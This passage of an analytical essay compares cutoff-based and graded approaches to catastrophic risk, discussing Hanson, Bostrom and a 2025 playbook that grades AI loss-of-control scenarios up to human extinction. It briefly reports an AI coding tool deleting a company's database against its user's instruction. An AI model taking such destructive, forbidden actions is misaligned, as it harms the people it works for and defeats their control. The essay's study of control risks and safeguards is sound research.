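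Hanson is more doubtful about the whole argument. In a post on Overcoming Bias, he notes that the literature already describes many advantages and many problems of governance. He thinks it is fair for Bostrom to look for unappreciated advantages, but wants people to look equally hard for unappreciated problems. He also repeats the lawyers' warning that "bad cases make bad law". Some extreme and unlikely scenarios call for more governance and others for less, and he sees no easy way to weigh them against each other. He also worries that existing institutions handle extreme scenarios especially badly, and cites policymakers' response to fears about nanotechnology.

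Hanson's warning applies even more strongly to a curve than to Bostrom's version. Under Bostrom's test, a speculative 1 percent chance of extinction does not count. If policy follows expected deaths, that same speculative chance counts as much as the certain death of 80 million people. The far end of the curve can dominate the total, even though it has the least evidence behind it. *Why De Minimis?* (Adler 2007) calls rules for ignoring trivial risks "a widespread feature of U.S. risk regulation". Such rules would exclude the wildest speculation, but only by adding a new cutoff.

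Hanson would give priority to improving the quality of governance, so that societies could get more of its benefits with fewer of its drawbacks. This advice does not depend on any cutoff and would be sensible in both world A and world B.

### A recent scheme with degrees

The *Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), by Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues at the AI safety organization Apollo Research, explicitly grades cases in which people lose control of an AI system into three degrees. "Deviation" covers harm that is small and easy to contain, as when an AI coding tool deleted a company's database after its user had told it not to change anything. "Bounded" loss of control does great damage that people can contain, though perhaps at great cost. "Strict" loss of control is permanent and as severe as possible, such as human extinction would be.

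The researchers found 40 scenarios for loss of control in 130 publications. Only 12 were concrete enough for them to estimate the economic damage. They plotted these 12 by severity (how many people suffer and how badly) and persistence (how hard the harm is to stop). Eight were Bounded, four were Strict, and none was mild enough to count as a Deviation. All four Strict scenarios ended in extinction.

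The middle category is useful because two thirds of the concrete scenarios fell between an ordinary mishap and the end of humanity. A scheme that separated only extinction from everything else would have grouped them with a deleted database. Different degrees of harm may also need different responses, since an emergency plan can help with a disaster that people can contain but not with extinction, which would leave nobody to carry it out.

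But there are still cutoffs between the degrees. Stix and colleagues place the lower one at $1.4 billion of damage, adapted from a threshold the US government used in 2011 to identify national-level events. The upper one is existential catastrophe, for which they found no agreed figure. They say neither boundary is exact. Within the Bounded category, the worst cases can cost hundreds of thousands of times as much as the mildest.

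The measurements are cruder than a plot with two axes suggests, because the researchers had too little information to estimate persistence separately and used the same dollar figure for both axes. Severity is also hard to express in money. Their scale is logarithmic and runs from 0 for $1 to 100 for $550 trillion, roughly their figure for extinction. World output is now over $100 trillion a year, so halving it for a decade, which is Bostrom's economic benchmark, would cost more than $500 trillion. Civilization could survive that loss, but it would score almost the same as extinction.

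Economic damage also fails to capture some of the worst outcomes. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) distinguish extinction from irreversible collapse and from permanent disempowerment, in which people lose any real influence over the future of civilization. Disempowered people might still be alive and prosperous, so this outcome could score close to zero on a scale of either economic damage or deaths. The paper defines collapse as the permanent loss of humanity's ability to preserve or rebuild a viable civilization, with no figure for deaths or GDP. That avoids an arbitrary number, but a disaster still either meets the definition or does not.

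The *Playbook* also does not discuss how likely each scenario is, so it provides a scale of severity but not the probabilities that a curve would need. Its practical advice does allow for degrees, because a developer can follow it to a greater or lesser extent. Stix and colleagues recommend giving each AI system only the tools and permissions that its task requires, and keeping some systems out of critical settings such as power grids and the military.

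But when they turn to the future, they combine the Bounded and Strict degrees and ask a yes-or-no question. They define a "state of vulnerability" as one in which an advanced AI system has, or could get, enough abilities and access to cause loss of control as soon as something goes wrong. They think society will probably reach this state, and that some malfunction will then almost certainly cause a loss of control unless people keep preventing it. Their argument does not distinguish a loss of control that costs $2 billion from one that kills everyone.
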